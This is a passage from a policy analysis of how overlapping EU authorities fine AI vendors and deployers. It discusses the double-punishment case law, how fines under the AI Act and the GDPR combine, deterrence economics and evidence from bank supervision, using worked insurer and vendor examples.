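The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Volkswagen Group Italia and Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2023) established that the protection applies to cases already under way as well as new ones. Once the German decision was final, Volkswagen could use it against the older Italian fine. The Court left it to the Italian court to decide whether the facts were identical. It noted that lax supervision in Germany is different conduct from selling cars in Italy, but also that the prosecutors had counted Italian sales in calculating the €995 million.

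If the facts were identical, Italy could keep its fine only if it met the conditions for a double penalty. Two of them caused little difficulty. The Italian fine was 0.5% of the German one, so the burden was not excessive, and Volkswagen could have foreseen penalties in more than one country. But the Italian authority and the German prosecutors had not coordinated, even though their cases overlapped for some months. The prosecutors had approached Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation in criminal justice, but the Italian authority took no part. Italy's government argued that only the total size of the penalties should matter. The Court rejected this and held that the practical difficulties of working across borders do not excuse a failure to coordinate.

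The ruling looks harsh on the Italian authority, which fined Volkswagen almost two years before Germany did. But it gives authorities a strong reason to contact each other early, because a small and otherwise reasonable fine can fail if they do not work together.

The ruling also gives companies a reason to quickly settle the case with the smallest fine. The Commission warned the Court that a company might seek a conviction in one country solely to gain protection in another. The Court saw no sign of that here, which is unsurprising because Volkswagen had accepted a €1 billion fine. An AI vendor that expected a fine of €500,000 from one authority and €20 million from another would have more to gain by paying the smaller one at once. Authorities can reduce this risk by checking whether another authority has an open case before they close their own.

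### The European Court of Human Rights

*A and B v. Norway*, the main judgment under Protocol No. 7, is about individuals who hid income from the tax authorities. A had failed to declare about €360,000. In November 2008 the tax office imposed a penalty of 30% of the tax due. Just over three months later, a criminal court sentenced A to a year in prison for tax fraud, taking the earlier penalty into account. B's case was similar. The judges held by sixteen votes to one that there was no double punishment (European Court of Human Rights, *The ne bis in idem principle*, 2016).

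The test is whether the two cases were "sufficiently closely connected in substance and in time". Under the European Court of Human Rights' *A and B v. Norway* (2016), courts should consider whether:

- the cases deal with different aspects of the misconduct and have complementary purposes
- the person could foresee both of them
- the authorities avoided collecting and assessing the same evidence twice, so that one case used facts established in the other
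- the authority that finished last took the earlier penalty into account, which matters most

The judges added that the cases need not run at the same time from start to finish, but must be close enough in time to protect people from long uncertainty.

Norway won its case because its tax office and criminal court had worked from shared facts and the criminal court had adjusted its sentence. Finland had lost an earlier case, *Nykänen*, on similar facts. Its tax and criminal proceedings ran at much the same time, but separately, and neither authority considered the other's penalty. Iceland lost *Bragi Guðmundur Kristjánsson v. Iceland* (2021) over tax surcharges followed by a criminal conviction. The European Court of Human Rights' headnote mentions a "considerable overlap between investigations". Repeated questioning is therefore a legal risk for the authorities as well as a burden on the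 company. If four authorities each made the vendor explain the same update from the beginning, the vendor could later use that to challenge their fines.

The two European courts reason differently. The human rights court treats two closely connected cases as a single response, so nobody has been punished twice. The EU Court accepts that a second penalty limits a fundamental right and asks whether the authorities can justify the limit. In practice, the courts examine nearly the same things, and the EU Court cites *A and B* in its own judgments. The EU Court is somewhat more explicit that the authorities must actually coordinate and that the rules must make this coordination predictable in advance.

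The human rights court also considers how much stigma a penalty carries. It more readily accepts combined penalties when one of them is far from ordinary criminal law, such as a routine tax surcharge. By that reasoning, two regulatory fines for a badly tested update should be easier to combine than two criminal prosecutions.

Protocol No. 7 binds only the countries that have ratified it, and the UK, Germany and the Netherlands had not done so when the court ruled. Germany and the Netherlands must still follow the EU Charter in cases under EU law, but the UK has left the EU. A British insurer facing fines from both the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority would probably have to argue that the total was unfair under each regulator's own penalty rules.

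The European Court of Human Rights has said that the surest way to comply is to bring the different strands together at some point in a single procedure. No such procedure exists for an AI failure that breaks privacy, insurance, device and AI law, so authorities have to coordinate to get the same effect.

### Earlier fines under the AI Act and the GDPR

The AI Act directs authorities to consider fines that others have already imposed. Article 99(7), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII Penalties* reproduces as amended, lists factors for deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. Point (b) covers fines by other market surveillance authorities for the same infringement. Point (c) is "whether administrative fines have already been applied by other authorities" for breaches of other EU or national laws that result from the same act or omission. If the data protection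 authority has fined the insurer for misusing health data, the authority enforcing the AI Act must therefore take that fine into account where appropriate.

The Act does not fix how much weight an earlier fine should have. The second authority could deduct all of it, part of it or, with good reasons, nothing. The duty also applies only to fines already imposed, so the authority that fines first does not have to reduce its fine to allow for later ones.

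Points (b) and (c) seem to leave a gap. The insurance supervisor might fine the vendor under the AI Act for a badly tested pricing system, and the device authority might then fine it under the same Act for a badly tested symptom checker. If these are different infringements, point (b) does not apply, and neither does point (c), which concerns breaches of other laws. The device authority could still consider the earlier fine under its general duty to weigh all relevant circumstances, but neither of the points on multiple fines would require it to.

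The European Union's July amendment requires the AI Office to use the same factors when it fines a provider. The Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores an order. For a vendor with a yearly turnover of €1 billion, that is about €137,000 a day. These payments are meant to make a company comply rather than to punish it, so they probably fall outside *ne bis in idem*, but they could add up to a large sum if the company holds out for long.

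Under GDPR Article 83(3), when a company breaks several GDPR provisions through the same or linked processing, the total fine "shall not exceed the amount specified for the gravest infringement". A data protection authority therefore can't add the maximum fine for unlawful use of health data to the maximum for poor security if the operations are linked. This limit covers only GDPR breaches, so it doesn't restrict a fine under the AI Act. The GDPR also has no counterpart to Article 99(7)(c) of the AI Act, but it lets authorities consider any other mitigating factor, which could include an earlier fine.

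The order of the fines may therefore matter. If the data protection authority fines first, the AI Act requires the next authority to consider that fine. If the data protection authority fines second, it has to rely on the GDPR's general wording and the *bpost* test, which should lead to much the same result but with more room for dispute.

The AI Act and the GDPR each set their own caps on fines, and a company that breaks both laws is not limited to the higher one. The words "whichever is higher" in the AI Act compare only that Act's own two limits, a fixed sum and a share of the company's turnover. For breaches of the main high-risk duties, these are €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion has a cap of €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €40 million has a cap of €1.2 million. The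 2026 amendment extended this lower cap to slightly larger companies, called small mid-caps, except for breaches of the Act's outright bans.

### What the insurer and the vendor could face

With yearly turnovers of €2 billion and €1 billion, the insurer and the vendor would face these caps:

| Company | GDPR cap | AI Act cap | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | €80 million (4%) | €60 million (3%) | €140 million |
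| Vendor | €20 million (2%) | €30 million (3%) | €50 million |

These caps depend on which articles each company broke. The insurer's 4% cap applies to breaches of the GDPR's basic principles or of people's rights, such as using health data to set prices without a valid legal basis. If the authority could prove only poor security, the cap would drop to 2%, or €40 million. The vendor's 2% cap applies if it handled the records on the insurer's behalf and broke the security duties. If it had also used them for its own purposes, such as improving its product, it could become a controller and face a 4% cap.

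Under the AI Act, the 3% cap applies to breaches of providers' duties in Article 16 and deployers' duties in Article 26. Article 99 does not list the duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, so national law sets the penalty if the insurer skipped that assessment. The insurer could argue that it met its monitoring duty by following the governance rules for insurers. If that argument succeeded, it would remove one of the main grounds for a fine.

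Total penalties could exceed the sums in the table. Member states set their own penalties under insurance law, device law and DORA, which could be added to these sums. If two authorities enforced the AI Act against the vendor for separate infringements, each could fine it up to €30 million. Giving an authority misleading information carries a separate fine capped at 1%, which is €20 million for the insurer and €10 million for the vendor. *Ne bis in idem* would not prevent that fine, because misleading an authority is a different act from releasing a bad update. Cruise's fines after its robotaxi crash were all for what it had told officials.

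An order to refund customers would also be separate from any fines. The EU Court does not treat a measure that only repairs the damage as criminal, so the insurer could have to refund customers and also pay fines for overcharging them.

Each cap is the most an authority could impose for the worst breach, not a prediction of the actual fine. Article 99(7) lists many factors that can justify a lower fine, including whether the company cooperated, made prompt repairs and reported the problem itself. The two companies' caps total €190 million, but neither company faces that full amount.

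### Applying the test to the insurer example

Suppose the data protection authority fines the insurer €25 million for unlawfully using health data to set prices. The insurance supervisor, enforcing the AI Act, then considers fining the insurer for failing to monitor the pricing system.

Both fines would almost certainly count as criminal. Tielemans expected fines under the GDPR and the newer digital laws to qualify because they are severe and punitive. In the Volkswagen case, the EU Court considered a maximum fine of €5 million severe enough.

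A final decision is less likely to exist when the supervisor begins. Tielemans points out that parallel cases may all still be open, and an insurer that appeals the first fine keeps it from becoming final. The protection would apply only when one of the cases ended, and the supervisor might then have to defend a fine it had already imposed.

The insurer and the vendor are separate companies, so a fine on one does not protect the other from being fined too. The data protection authority could fine the insurer for its use of the health data, and the market surveillance authority could fine the vendor for its testing, without raising the issue of double punishment.

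The main dispute would probably be whether the facts are identical. The insurer would say that both authorities are punishing it for overcharging the same customers with the same system over the same period. The supervisor could answer that failing to monitor a system is different conduct from using data unlawfully, much as the EU Court distinguished poor supervision in Germany from selling cars in Italy. If the second fine were for the leak, the insurer's case would be weaker still, because showing records to the wrong people is a different event from calculating a price.

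The vendor would have a better argument than the insurer, because its only wrongful act may have been releasing an update it had not tested properly. An authority that wanted to fine it separately for the leak and the medical advice would have to show that these were distinct failures, perhaps because different teams skipped different tests.

If the facts were identical, the authorities would have to justify the second fine. Different laws would apply, and the double penalty would be foreseeable, since the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force and Article 99(7) allows for fines under both. It could be harder to show that the two fines serve different aims. The AI Act protects health and safety as well as fundamental rights, but unfair pricing mainly affects the rights, and the insurer could argue that the GDPR already protects those. The supervisor should therefore explain what its own fine adds,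 such as punishing the lack of human oversight, rather than describe the harm to customers again.

The duty to cooperate in the amended Article 77 would help with coordination, since it resembles the Belgian law that the EU Court approved of. The authorities would still have to show that they had cooperated in practice. A shared file and joint interviews would be strong evidence of this, but an exchange of letters at the end would be weak. The AI Office would have more difficulty, because it can use information collected with its investigation powers only for the purposes of the AI Act.

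For the total to be proportionate, the supervisor has to account for the data protection authority's €25 million fine when setting its own. Suppose it would have fined the insurer €18 million if nobody else had acted. It might find that €10 million of this reflects the harm to overcharged customers, which the authority has already punished, and that €8 million reflects the failure to monitor the system. It could then impose €8 million, for a total of €33 million instead of €43 million. Deducting the whole €25 million would leave no fine, and the monitoring failure would go unpunished. These amounts are invented, but a court could check a calculation set out this way.

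### Three ways to limit the total

The supervisor's calculation is an example of offsetting, in which each authority reduces its fine to allow for earlier ones. Authorities could instead negotiate one global settlement with the company, or legislators could cap the combined penalties that different authorities impose for the same facts. The table applies each method to the insurer's fines of €25 million and €18 million.

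| Method | Insurer's total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | €43 million | Punishes the same harm twice |
| Offsetting | €33 million | Depends on the second authority's judgment and on the first fine surviving an appeal |
| Global settlement | Whatever everyone agrees | Any authority can stay out |
| Shared ceiling of €80 million | €43 million | Affects only very large fines |

Offsetting has the best legal support. Article 99(7) points towards it, and the human rights court thinks an excessive burden is least likely where a formal offsetting mechanism exists. Offsetting also lets each authority decide its own case. But it has a practical weakness. In *bpost*, the competition authority took the €2.3 million postal fine into account, and a court later annulled that fine, so bpost had received credit for money it did not owe. An authority could guard against this by stating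 the exact deduction and, if national law allows, reserving the right to add it back to the fine.

A global settlement could end all the cases together, with one agreed account of the facts and one total penalty that the authorities divide. That would spare the company years of uncertainty and give a court clear evidence that the authorities coordinated. But every authority needs the legal power to settle, and an authority that stays out can still bring its own case, as Italy's did in the Volkswagen affair. The company also has to agree, so authorities may accept a lower total or a vaguer account of what went wrong to get a deal.

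If the AI Office accepts binding commitments from a company, it closes only its own case under the AI Act, and other authorities may still penalise the company. In *Nordzucker*, the EU Court held that a formal finding of a breach can trigger *ne bis in idem*, the rule against trying or punishing someone twice for the same acts, even without a fine. Commitments accepted without such a finding offer weaker protection because they may not count as a decision on the merits. A company that wanted lasting protection might have to admit the breach, which would help customers who sue it.

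A shared ceiling would extend the idea behind GDPR Article 83(3) to several laws at once. If the ceiling were the highest single cap, the insurer's maximum penalty would fall from €140 million to €80 million, and the vendor's from €50 million to €30 million. Many people wrongly believe the AI Act already contains roughly this rule. A shared ceiling would make the worst case easier to predict, but it would not stop authorities from punishing the same harm twice with fines that total less than the ceiling. Authorities could also rush to fine first, since one that used most of the ceiling would leave little for the others, whatever they later discovered.

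Offsetting seems the best default because it works even when authorities finish at different times and disagree about the law. To improve it, authorities should tell each other the fine they are considering before they announce it, and each should publish what it deducted and why. They could also add a ceiling to guard against extreme totals, provided they agree beforehand how to divide it. A global settlement makes most sense when the company accepts the facts and every authority with a case is willing to join.

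## How several regulators change a developer's incentives

The prospect of penalties gives a developer a reason to spend money on safety before anything goes wrong. In the standard economic model of deterrence, a developer keeps adding tests and safeguards until the next euro spent on them would cut its expected penalties by less than a euro. An expected penalty is a fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) sets out its modern form.

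### The deterrence model

Suppose a failure does harm *h*, an authority penalises it with probability *p*, and the fine is *f*. The expected penalty is then *p* × *f*. When this equals *h*, the developer on average loses as much from a failure as everyone else does, so it takes the right amount of care. The correct fine is *h*/*p*. If an authority penalises half of all failures and each does €100 million of harm, the fine should be €200 million.

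A developer's expected penalty is the sum, across all authorities, of each one's fine multiplied by its chance of acting. This total deters the right amount when it equals the harm.

Suppose an extra test would make a €100 million failure one percentage point less likely. The test prevents €1 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. A developer that expects €100 million in penalties for a failure will pay up to €1 million for the test. If it expects €300 million, it will pay up to €3 million, and if it expects €30 million, only €300,000.

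The simple version of the model assumes that:

- the developer knows the chance and size of each fine, and doesn't mind risk for its own sake
- it can afford to pay
- authorities measure the harm correctly and never penalise the wrong company
- a failure costs the developer nothing else, such as customers or damages
- the developer pays whenever its product does harm, whether or not it broke a rule

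The last assumption fits AI law badly, since most fines under the AI Act are for breaching a duty. If the duty is clear, an oversized fine does little damage, because a company can avoid it by complying. But a company that complies pays nothing for the harm its product still does. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a driver whose car meets emissions standards but who drives too much because he doesn't pay for the remaining pollution. Similarly, a vendor that met every testing duty might sell its symptom checker too widely.

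### Three fines for one harm

Suppose the harm is €100 million and three authorities each have a 50% chance of acting. If each sets its fine as if it were the only one, it will choose €200 million. The expected total is 3 × 0.5 × €200 million, or €300 million, which is three times the harm. If the authorities plan their fines together, each will choose about €67 million.

Legal caps may keep total fines well below the harm. For example, the vendor's caps under the GDPR and the AI Act add up to only €50 million. Even if each authority had a 50% chance of imposing its maximum, the expected total would be €25 million, a quarter of a €100 million harm. Removing one authority would weaken deterrence further. Extra fines deter too much only if the existing ones were already about right, which is more likely when the harm is small compared with the caps.

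A failure can also cost a developer business. *Overenforcement* (Bierschbach and Stein, 2005) defines its title term as a total sanction, legal and extralegal, above the best amount for deterrence. If a failure that did €100 million of harm always cost the developer €40 million in lost business, the expected fines should add up to only €60 million. However, lost business may have little to do with the size of the harm, since a failure like the insurer's overcharging may get no publicity.

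When legislators or authorities can't adjust penalties, Bierschbach and Stein suggest changing the rules of evidence or procedure to make liability less likely. For example, a second authority might need stronger proof. Such changes seem unnecessary for most AI failures, because authorities can usually choose a lower fine, and requiring stronger proof would also protect developers that had done serious harm.

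### Backup and free-riding

The oldest argument for overlap, which comes from engineering, is that duplicate agencies insure the public against the failure of any one of them. The political scientist Martin Landau made this argument in 1969. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) compares the duplication to a jumbo jet's engines, since the jet can usually land safely after losing one. If three authorities each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a failure, they all miss it only 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

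The argument depends on the authorities learning of failures independently. If all three wait for the same incident report from the vendor, they will all learn of the failure or all miss it, so three are no more likely to catch it than one. They are more likely to catch it if one hears from hospitals, another from customers who complain about prices, and a third from people whose data leaked.

Gersen's main objection is that officials, unlike a plane's engines, may free-ride, doing less because they expect someone else to do the work. If each of the three authorities relies on the others and its chance of noticing a failure falls to 10%, together they catch only 27.1% of failures, while one diligent authority with a 50% chance would catch half. The single authority does better whenever each of the three has less than about a 21% chance.

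In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) modelled a government that chooses how many agencies to give a task to, where the agencies have their own aims and decide how hard to work. Having several agencies helps when their aims conflict with the government's. It helps less when even one agency's aims are similar to the government's, and several agencies may then achieve less than one would. A second agency may also be unnecessary if the government can threaten to take the task away from the first.

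Free-riding therefore seems most likely among authorities that all want AI to be safe. Each must still apply its own law, but it might assume that another has tested the model, especially if few of its own staff know how to test one. Gersen also points out that politicians often see only the combined result of several agencies' work, so they can't tell which agency did too little. Written agreements on which authority tests what would make it easier to tell.

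The table combines these detection rates with the fines of €200 million from the earlier example.

| Arrangement | Failures caught | Expected total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One authority with a 50% chance | 50% | €100 million |
| Three with a 50% chance each, which fine only what they find themselves | 87.5% | €300 million |
| Three with a 50% chance each, which share everything they find | 87.5% | €525 million |
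| Three with a 10% chance each, which fine only what they find themselves | 27.1% | €60 million |

Sharing evidence raises the expected total fine because any one discovery leads to three fines. Authorities that start to share evidence should therefore lower their fines. In this example, the three fines should add up to about €114 million rather than €600 million. Free-riding lowers the expected total, so a developer facing three authorities that each threaten €200 million may still have too little reason to be careful.

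### Capture and expertise

Another argument for overlap is that it can limit regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) found that dividing the tasks and the means of monitoring among several regulators can leave each less free to make private deals with a company. The result holds if regulators offer only deals that the company would accept whatever its private circumstances.

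In *The Public Management of Risk*, Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) applied the same idea to safety and found that having one body monitor a company before an accident and another investigate afterwards makes an investigation more likely and helps prevent regulatory capture. This makes sense for a symptom checker, because a body that approved the software may not want to discover that it missed something, while a data protection authority investigating the same update has no earlier approval to defend.

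In a related model, *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found that having two regulators instead of one reduced what a company earned from knowing more than its regulators did, but also made the use of resources less efficient.

The protection against capture also depends on the regulators staying separate. If one lead authority holds all the evidence and decides what the others see, a company needs to influence only that authority. Giving every authority access to a shared file preserves more of the protection, and so does letting each one act alone.

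Authorities also have different expertise, which is useful whatever their motives, but it means they can't fully back each other up. If only the device authority can recognise bad medical advice, the chance of catching it is that authority's 50%, not 87.5%. The others help mainly when the problems have a common cause, as in the insurer example, and whichever authority finds one problem tells the rest.

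### Excess caution and conflicting demands

Companies plan for the mistakes that authorities sometimes make. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a company may take more precautions than a rule requires if the authority can't observe its precautions exactly, because the extra margin protects it from a mistaken penalty. A developer overseen by three authorities could be wrongly penalized by any of them, so it might add tests that cost more than the harm they prevent, or keep a useful medical product off the market.

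Strong deterrence is not always excessive, though. In *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement*, Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2024) considered companies that can comply, break the rules or stay out of a regulated activity. They found that regulators who also reward good compliance may do best to deter violations more strongly than the standard model recommends. For instance, a regulator that inspected careful developers less often could be strict with the others without driving everyone out of medical AI.

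Conflicting demands are more clearly harmful. Gersen warns that agencies administering the same law may interpret it differently. If, for example, one agency orders a vendor to keep its logs and another orders it to delete them, the vendor risks a penalty whatever it does. That penalty costs the vendor money without giving it a reason to be careful.

Polinsky and Shavell's treatment of mistakes shows how much they can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose one authority investigates half the time and can fine a developer €200 million. It wrongly clears 10% of the careless developers it investigates and wrongly fines 20% of the careful ones. A careless developer then expects to pay €90 million and a careful one €20 million. Being careful therefore saves €70 million in expected fines, compared with €100 million if the authority made no mistakes.

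### Self-reporting

Authorities learn of failures sooner if companies report them. Polinsky and Shavell show how to encourage this without weakening deterrence much. If a violator faces a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, staying silent costs it $100 on average, so it will report the violation if doing so lowers the fine to $99. The authority saves the cost of finding the violation, the company avoids the risk of the larger fine, and both may be able to limit the harm. An early report of a faulty symptom checker, for example, could keep people out of hospital.

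Getting a developer to report a failure is harder when several authorities are involved. Suppose three authorities can each fine a developer €100 million. If the developer stays silent, there is a 50% chance that they discover the failure and impose all three fines. If it reports the failure, all three authorities learn of it.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.5 × €300 million | €150 million |
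| Report, with a 60% discount from one authority | €40 million + €100 million + €100 million | €240 million |
| Report, with a 60% discount from all three | 3 × €40 million | €120 million |

One authority can't solve the problem alone. Even if it waived its whole fine, reporting would cost the developer €200 million, so the developer would still do better by staying silent. If all three authorities give the same discount, anything over 50% makes reporting the better choice. A 51% discount would cut the cost of reporting to €147 million and preserve almost all of the deterrent, whereas a 60% discount would weaken the deterrent more than necessary. The authorities therefore need to agree on a discount and announce it in advance.

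Without any discount, making reports compulsory would not be enough to make reporting the cheaper choice for the vendor. The authorities would also need to add a fine of more than €300 million for hiding the failure, which is far above the AI Act's caps for a company of the vendor's size.

Discounts on fines for companies that report themselves can also increase harm. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company that profits from a harmful practice over many periods, with a 40% chance of detection in each. In one version, a 50% discount for self-reporting led the company to do more of the harmful activity, keep quiet at first and plan to report in the third period. Expected harm rose from 7.9 to 9.2 units, and a 90% discount raised it to 11.6. When the basic fine was half as large, expected harm was much higher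 without a discount, at 14.6 units, and the 50% discount reduced it slightly, to 14.3.

The model describes misconduct that a company chooses because it is profitable. It applies to a vendor that keeps selling a system after its own staff have warned that the prices are wrong. It is less relevant to a bug that nobody has noticed, though skimping on the tests that would find the bug is also a choice. Authorities could keep the large discounts for companies that report a problem soon after discovering it, while also taking away what those companies earned from the problem.

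Discounts for self-reporting work only if a developer that stays silent risks being caught. Auriol, Hjelmeng and Soreide conclude in *The Economics of Corporate Liability and Enforcement* that leniency for self-reporting complements independent investigation but cannot replace it. If the chance of discovery in the example fell from 50% to 20%, the expected cost of staying silent would be only €60 million, and a 60% discount from all three authorities would no longer make reporting cheaper.

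### When the fine falls on the deployer

So far the developer has paid the fines itself. If an authority fines an insurer for using a faulty system, the vendor that built it has a reason to improve it only if some of the cost reaches the vendor. This can happen in three ways:

- **Contracts.** The insurer may have a right to recover its losses, if the law allows this for fines. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to €2 million, a €20 million fine on the insurer costs the vendor at most a tenth of that amount.
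- **Lost sales.** The insurer may switch to another vendor, and other insurers may stop buying the system.
- **Liability.** The insurer's customers may sue the vendor directly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and does not require proof of fault, but the customer still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them.

In principle, it may not matter which company an authority fines. Polinsky and Shavell point out that two companies can divide the cost between themselves by contract. It does matter if the fined company can't afford the penalty, because part of it then goes unpaid. The argument also depends on the companies being able to negotiate, which is doubtful when a hospital buys a standard product from a large technology company.

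How many sales a developer loses depends on how easily its customers can leave. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor, a deployer and a regulator. In the model, a deployer that can't easily switch vendors has less use for evidence against its vendor, so it monitors the system less. The regulator then has less evidence, and the vendor spends less on reducing harm.

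In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. The vendor reduces it to 37% when switching is difficult for customers and to 27% when switching is easier. Adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real market, but the example may help explain why a regulator should not depend on customers to discipline a vendor. The insurer has probably connected the pricing system to its records and trained its staff to use it, so leaving could take months.

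The cost shrinks further as it passes along a longer supply chain. If the insurer recovers half of a €20 million fine from the vendor, and the vendor recovers half of that from the company that made the underlying model, the model's maker pays €5 million. Several authorities fining the insurer could therefore deter it too much and the model's maker too little. The insurer can watch its prices more closely or stop using AI, but it can't retrain the model. So at least one authority should be able to penalise each company whose choices could have prevented the failure.

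A penalty may have little effect on the manager who decides when to release an update. Admati and colleagues show that when misconduct is profitable, shareholders can change a manager's pay to cancel much of the effect of a fine, for example by giving the manager a larger stake in the company. Companies can also insure managers against personal fines.

### Safety, paperwork and legal defence

Testing reduces a developer's expected penalties by making a failure less likely. A developer can also reduce them without making its product any safer, because paperwork can make the developer look careful after a failure and lawyers can persuade an authority to reduce or drop a fine.

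Suppose a failure has a 10% chance of happening and would bring €100 million in expected penalties, equal to the harm it would cause. A €900,000 test that lowers the chance to 9% would save the developer €1 million, so it is worth buying. But the developer could also spend €1 million on lawyers who would cut the expected penalties by a fifth, saving it €2 million. Once it has hired them, the test would save only €800,000, which is less than it costs. The developer therefore skips the test, having spent more on lawyers than the test would have cost without making the product safer.

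If three uncoordinated authorities raised the expected penalties to €300 million, the test would be worth buying even if the developer also hired the lawyers. But the lawyers would also be worth three times as much, so the developer might hire more of them.

Overlap can also make a company fight harder in each case. Mikos's *Enforcing State Law in Congress's Shadow* describes this effect in the United States, where a conviction under state law can bring additional federal sanctions. Defendants may therefore contest the state charges more vigorously, which makes state law more expensive to enforce. States may also change the charges to avoid the federal sanctions, but may have to reduce their own penalties to do so. An AI developer might likewise dispute even minor findings if admitting a breach to one authority gave the others most of their case.

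Paperwork is harder to judge, because some of it improves safety. Logs can help engineers trace a fault, and a risk assessment may reveal a problem before release. But xAI had assessed Grok's privacy risks before the scandal, so a completed assessment is weak evidence of a safe product. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor provides exactly as much access and documentation as its customers require, because providing more would cost money and make penalties more likely.

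Extra authorities can also add paperwork directly. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues linked duplicate authorities to higher compliance costs for contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships.

Reducing fines for companies with compliance programmes carries a similar risk. In another of Admati and colleagues' examples, a voluntary programme raised the chance of detection from 40% to 60% in each period and earned the company a 40% discount on its fines. The discount made misconduct more profitable, and expected harm rose from 7.1 to 8.7 units. When the same programme was compulsory, with no discount, expected harm fell to 5.1 units. A programme that only looked effective would almost certainly make things worse, because the company would get the discount without a greater risk of detection.

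Authorities can make safety a better investment than paperwork by testing the product themselves instead of relying on the developer's documents. If they run the pricing system on sample customers and ask the symptom checker standard medical questions, the developer can't use its paperwork to hide a bad result.

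## What the evidence says about overlap and safety

No study found so far isolates the effect of overlapping regulators on AI developers' safety work. The closest evidence comes from banking, investment advice, pollution control and workplace safety, and most of it compares one regulator with another rather than one regulator with two. The effect of overlap seems to differ at each step between having several regulators and having safer products.

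| Does overlap raise it? | Answer from other industries | How well this carries over to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of problems | Probably, if the extra regulator is strict and has enough staff | Fairly well in principle, but AI products change much faster than banks |
| Compliance costs | Yes, slightly on average, and more when rules conflict | Well for small vendors, less well for the largest developers |
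| Disclosure | Unknown | Poorly |
| Actual safety | Unknown, though a single inspector does reduce injuries | Poorly |

### Detection

The most useful natural experiment is in American banking. Banks with a state charter answer to both a state and a federal regulator. After a 1994 law, the two began to take turns examining each bank, every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern). Because the regulators alternate on a set schedule, a bank can't pick the more lenient one in a bad year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

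Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners raised ratings more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns, but their lending grew at the same rate.

State examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high, which suggests that they were protecting the local economy. They were also more lenient in states that spent less on training and had fewer experienced examiners. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation, or for the idea that examiners are lenient with banks they hope to work for.

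The stricter examiners were probably seeing real problems. Banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners had were more likely to get into serious trouble later. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in the gap between the two ratings was associated with a 40% higher chance of trouble. The study can't establish that leniency caused the trouble, and the rotation covered only banks that began with a rating of 1 or 2. But the results suggest that a second regulator can find problems the first one misses, even under identical rules.

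Regulators with overlapping powers can find a problem and still be slow to fix it. Washington Mutual, a $300 billion savings bank, had two federal regulators when it failed in 2008. A congressional investigation largely blamed the failure on their inconsistent oversight, which had delayed corrective action.

One part of the banking study comes close to testing overlap. Before the switch to rotation, both regulators oversaw the state-chartered banks in every examination period. Agarwal and colleagues followed these banks for two years before and after the switch and compared them with similar banks and savings institutions that had only federal regulators. After the switch, the state-chartered banks got better ratings, had lower running costs and reported fewer bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a sign of looser supervision rather than healthier banks, which fits their other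 results.

Two regulators at once were therefore stricter, but also more expensive. But the rotation also halved how often the stricter regulator examined banks, so a yearly federal examination with no state examiner might have worked just as well. The study had no group of banks that could test this.

A change in how the United States oversees investment advisers also suggests that a regulator's quality matters more than the number of regulators. Starting in January 2012, the Dodd-Frank Act moved oversight of advisers who manage between $25 million and $100 million from the federal securities regulator to the states, but the rules stayed the same. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compared these advisers with larger ones that stayed under federal oversight, using data from 2009 to 2014. Client complaints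 rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year relative to the comparison group, or 30–40% of the usual rate.

It seems unlikely that complaints rose because state regulators were better at encouraging them, since the rise was largest in the states whose regulators had the fewest resources and among advisers located far from their regulator. The size of the effect is less certain, because the federal regulator had fewer advisers to watch after the change and may have supervised the comparison group better than before. The study gives reason to be wary of moving cases to a weaker authority, but it isn't evidence for having two authorities, because one regulator replaced the other and their powers never overlapped.

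For AI, a second authority is therefore worth having if it can examine the product itself. In the insurer example, a device authority that tests the symptom checker would add something, but a third authority that only reads the vendor's documents might add very little.

The banking results are harder to apply to AI in other respects. Bank examiners have a common rating scale and thousands of similar banks to compare, while AI supervisors have neither. An examination every 12 or 18 months would also miss most changes to a product like Grok, whose image tools changed several times in 16 months. Banks also prepared for the stricter federal examiners, and their costs, profits and reported bad loans began to change in the six months before those examiners arrived. A developer that knew when an authority would test its system could easily prepare too, so unannounced tests would be better.

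### What AI incident records can support

The closest study to this question for AI is *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026). It uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms. The researchers started with 1,365 records and narrowed them to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the oversight of deployed systems, leaving out scams, copyright disputes and similar cases. They also excluded malicious misuse, which may rule out scandals like Grok's.

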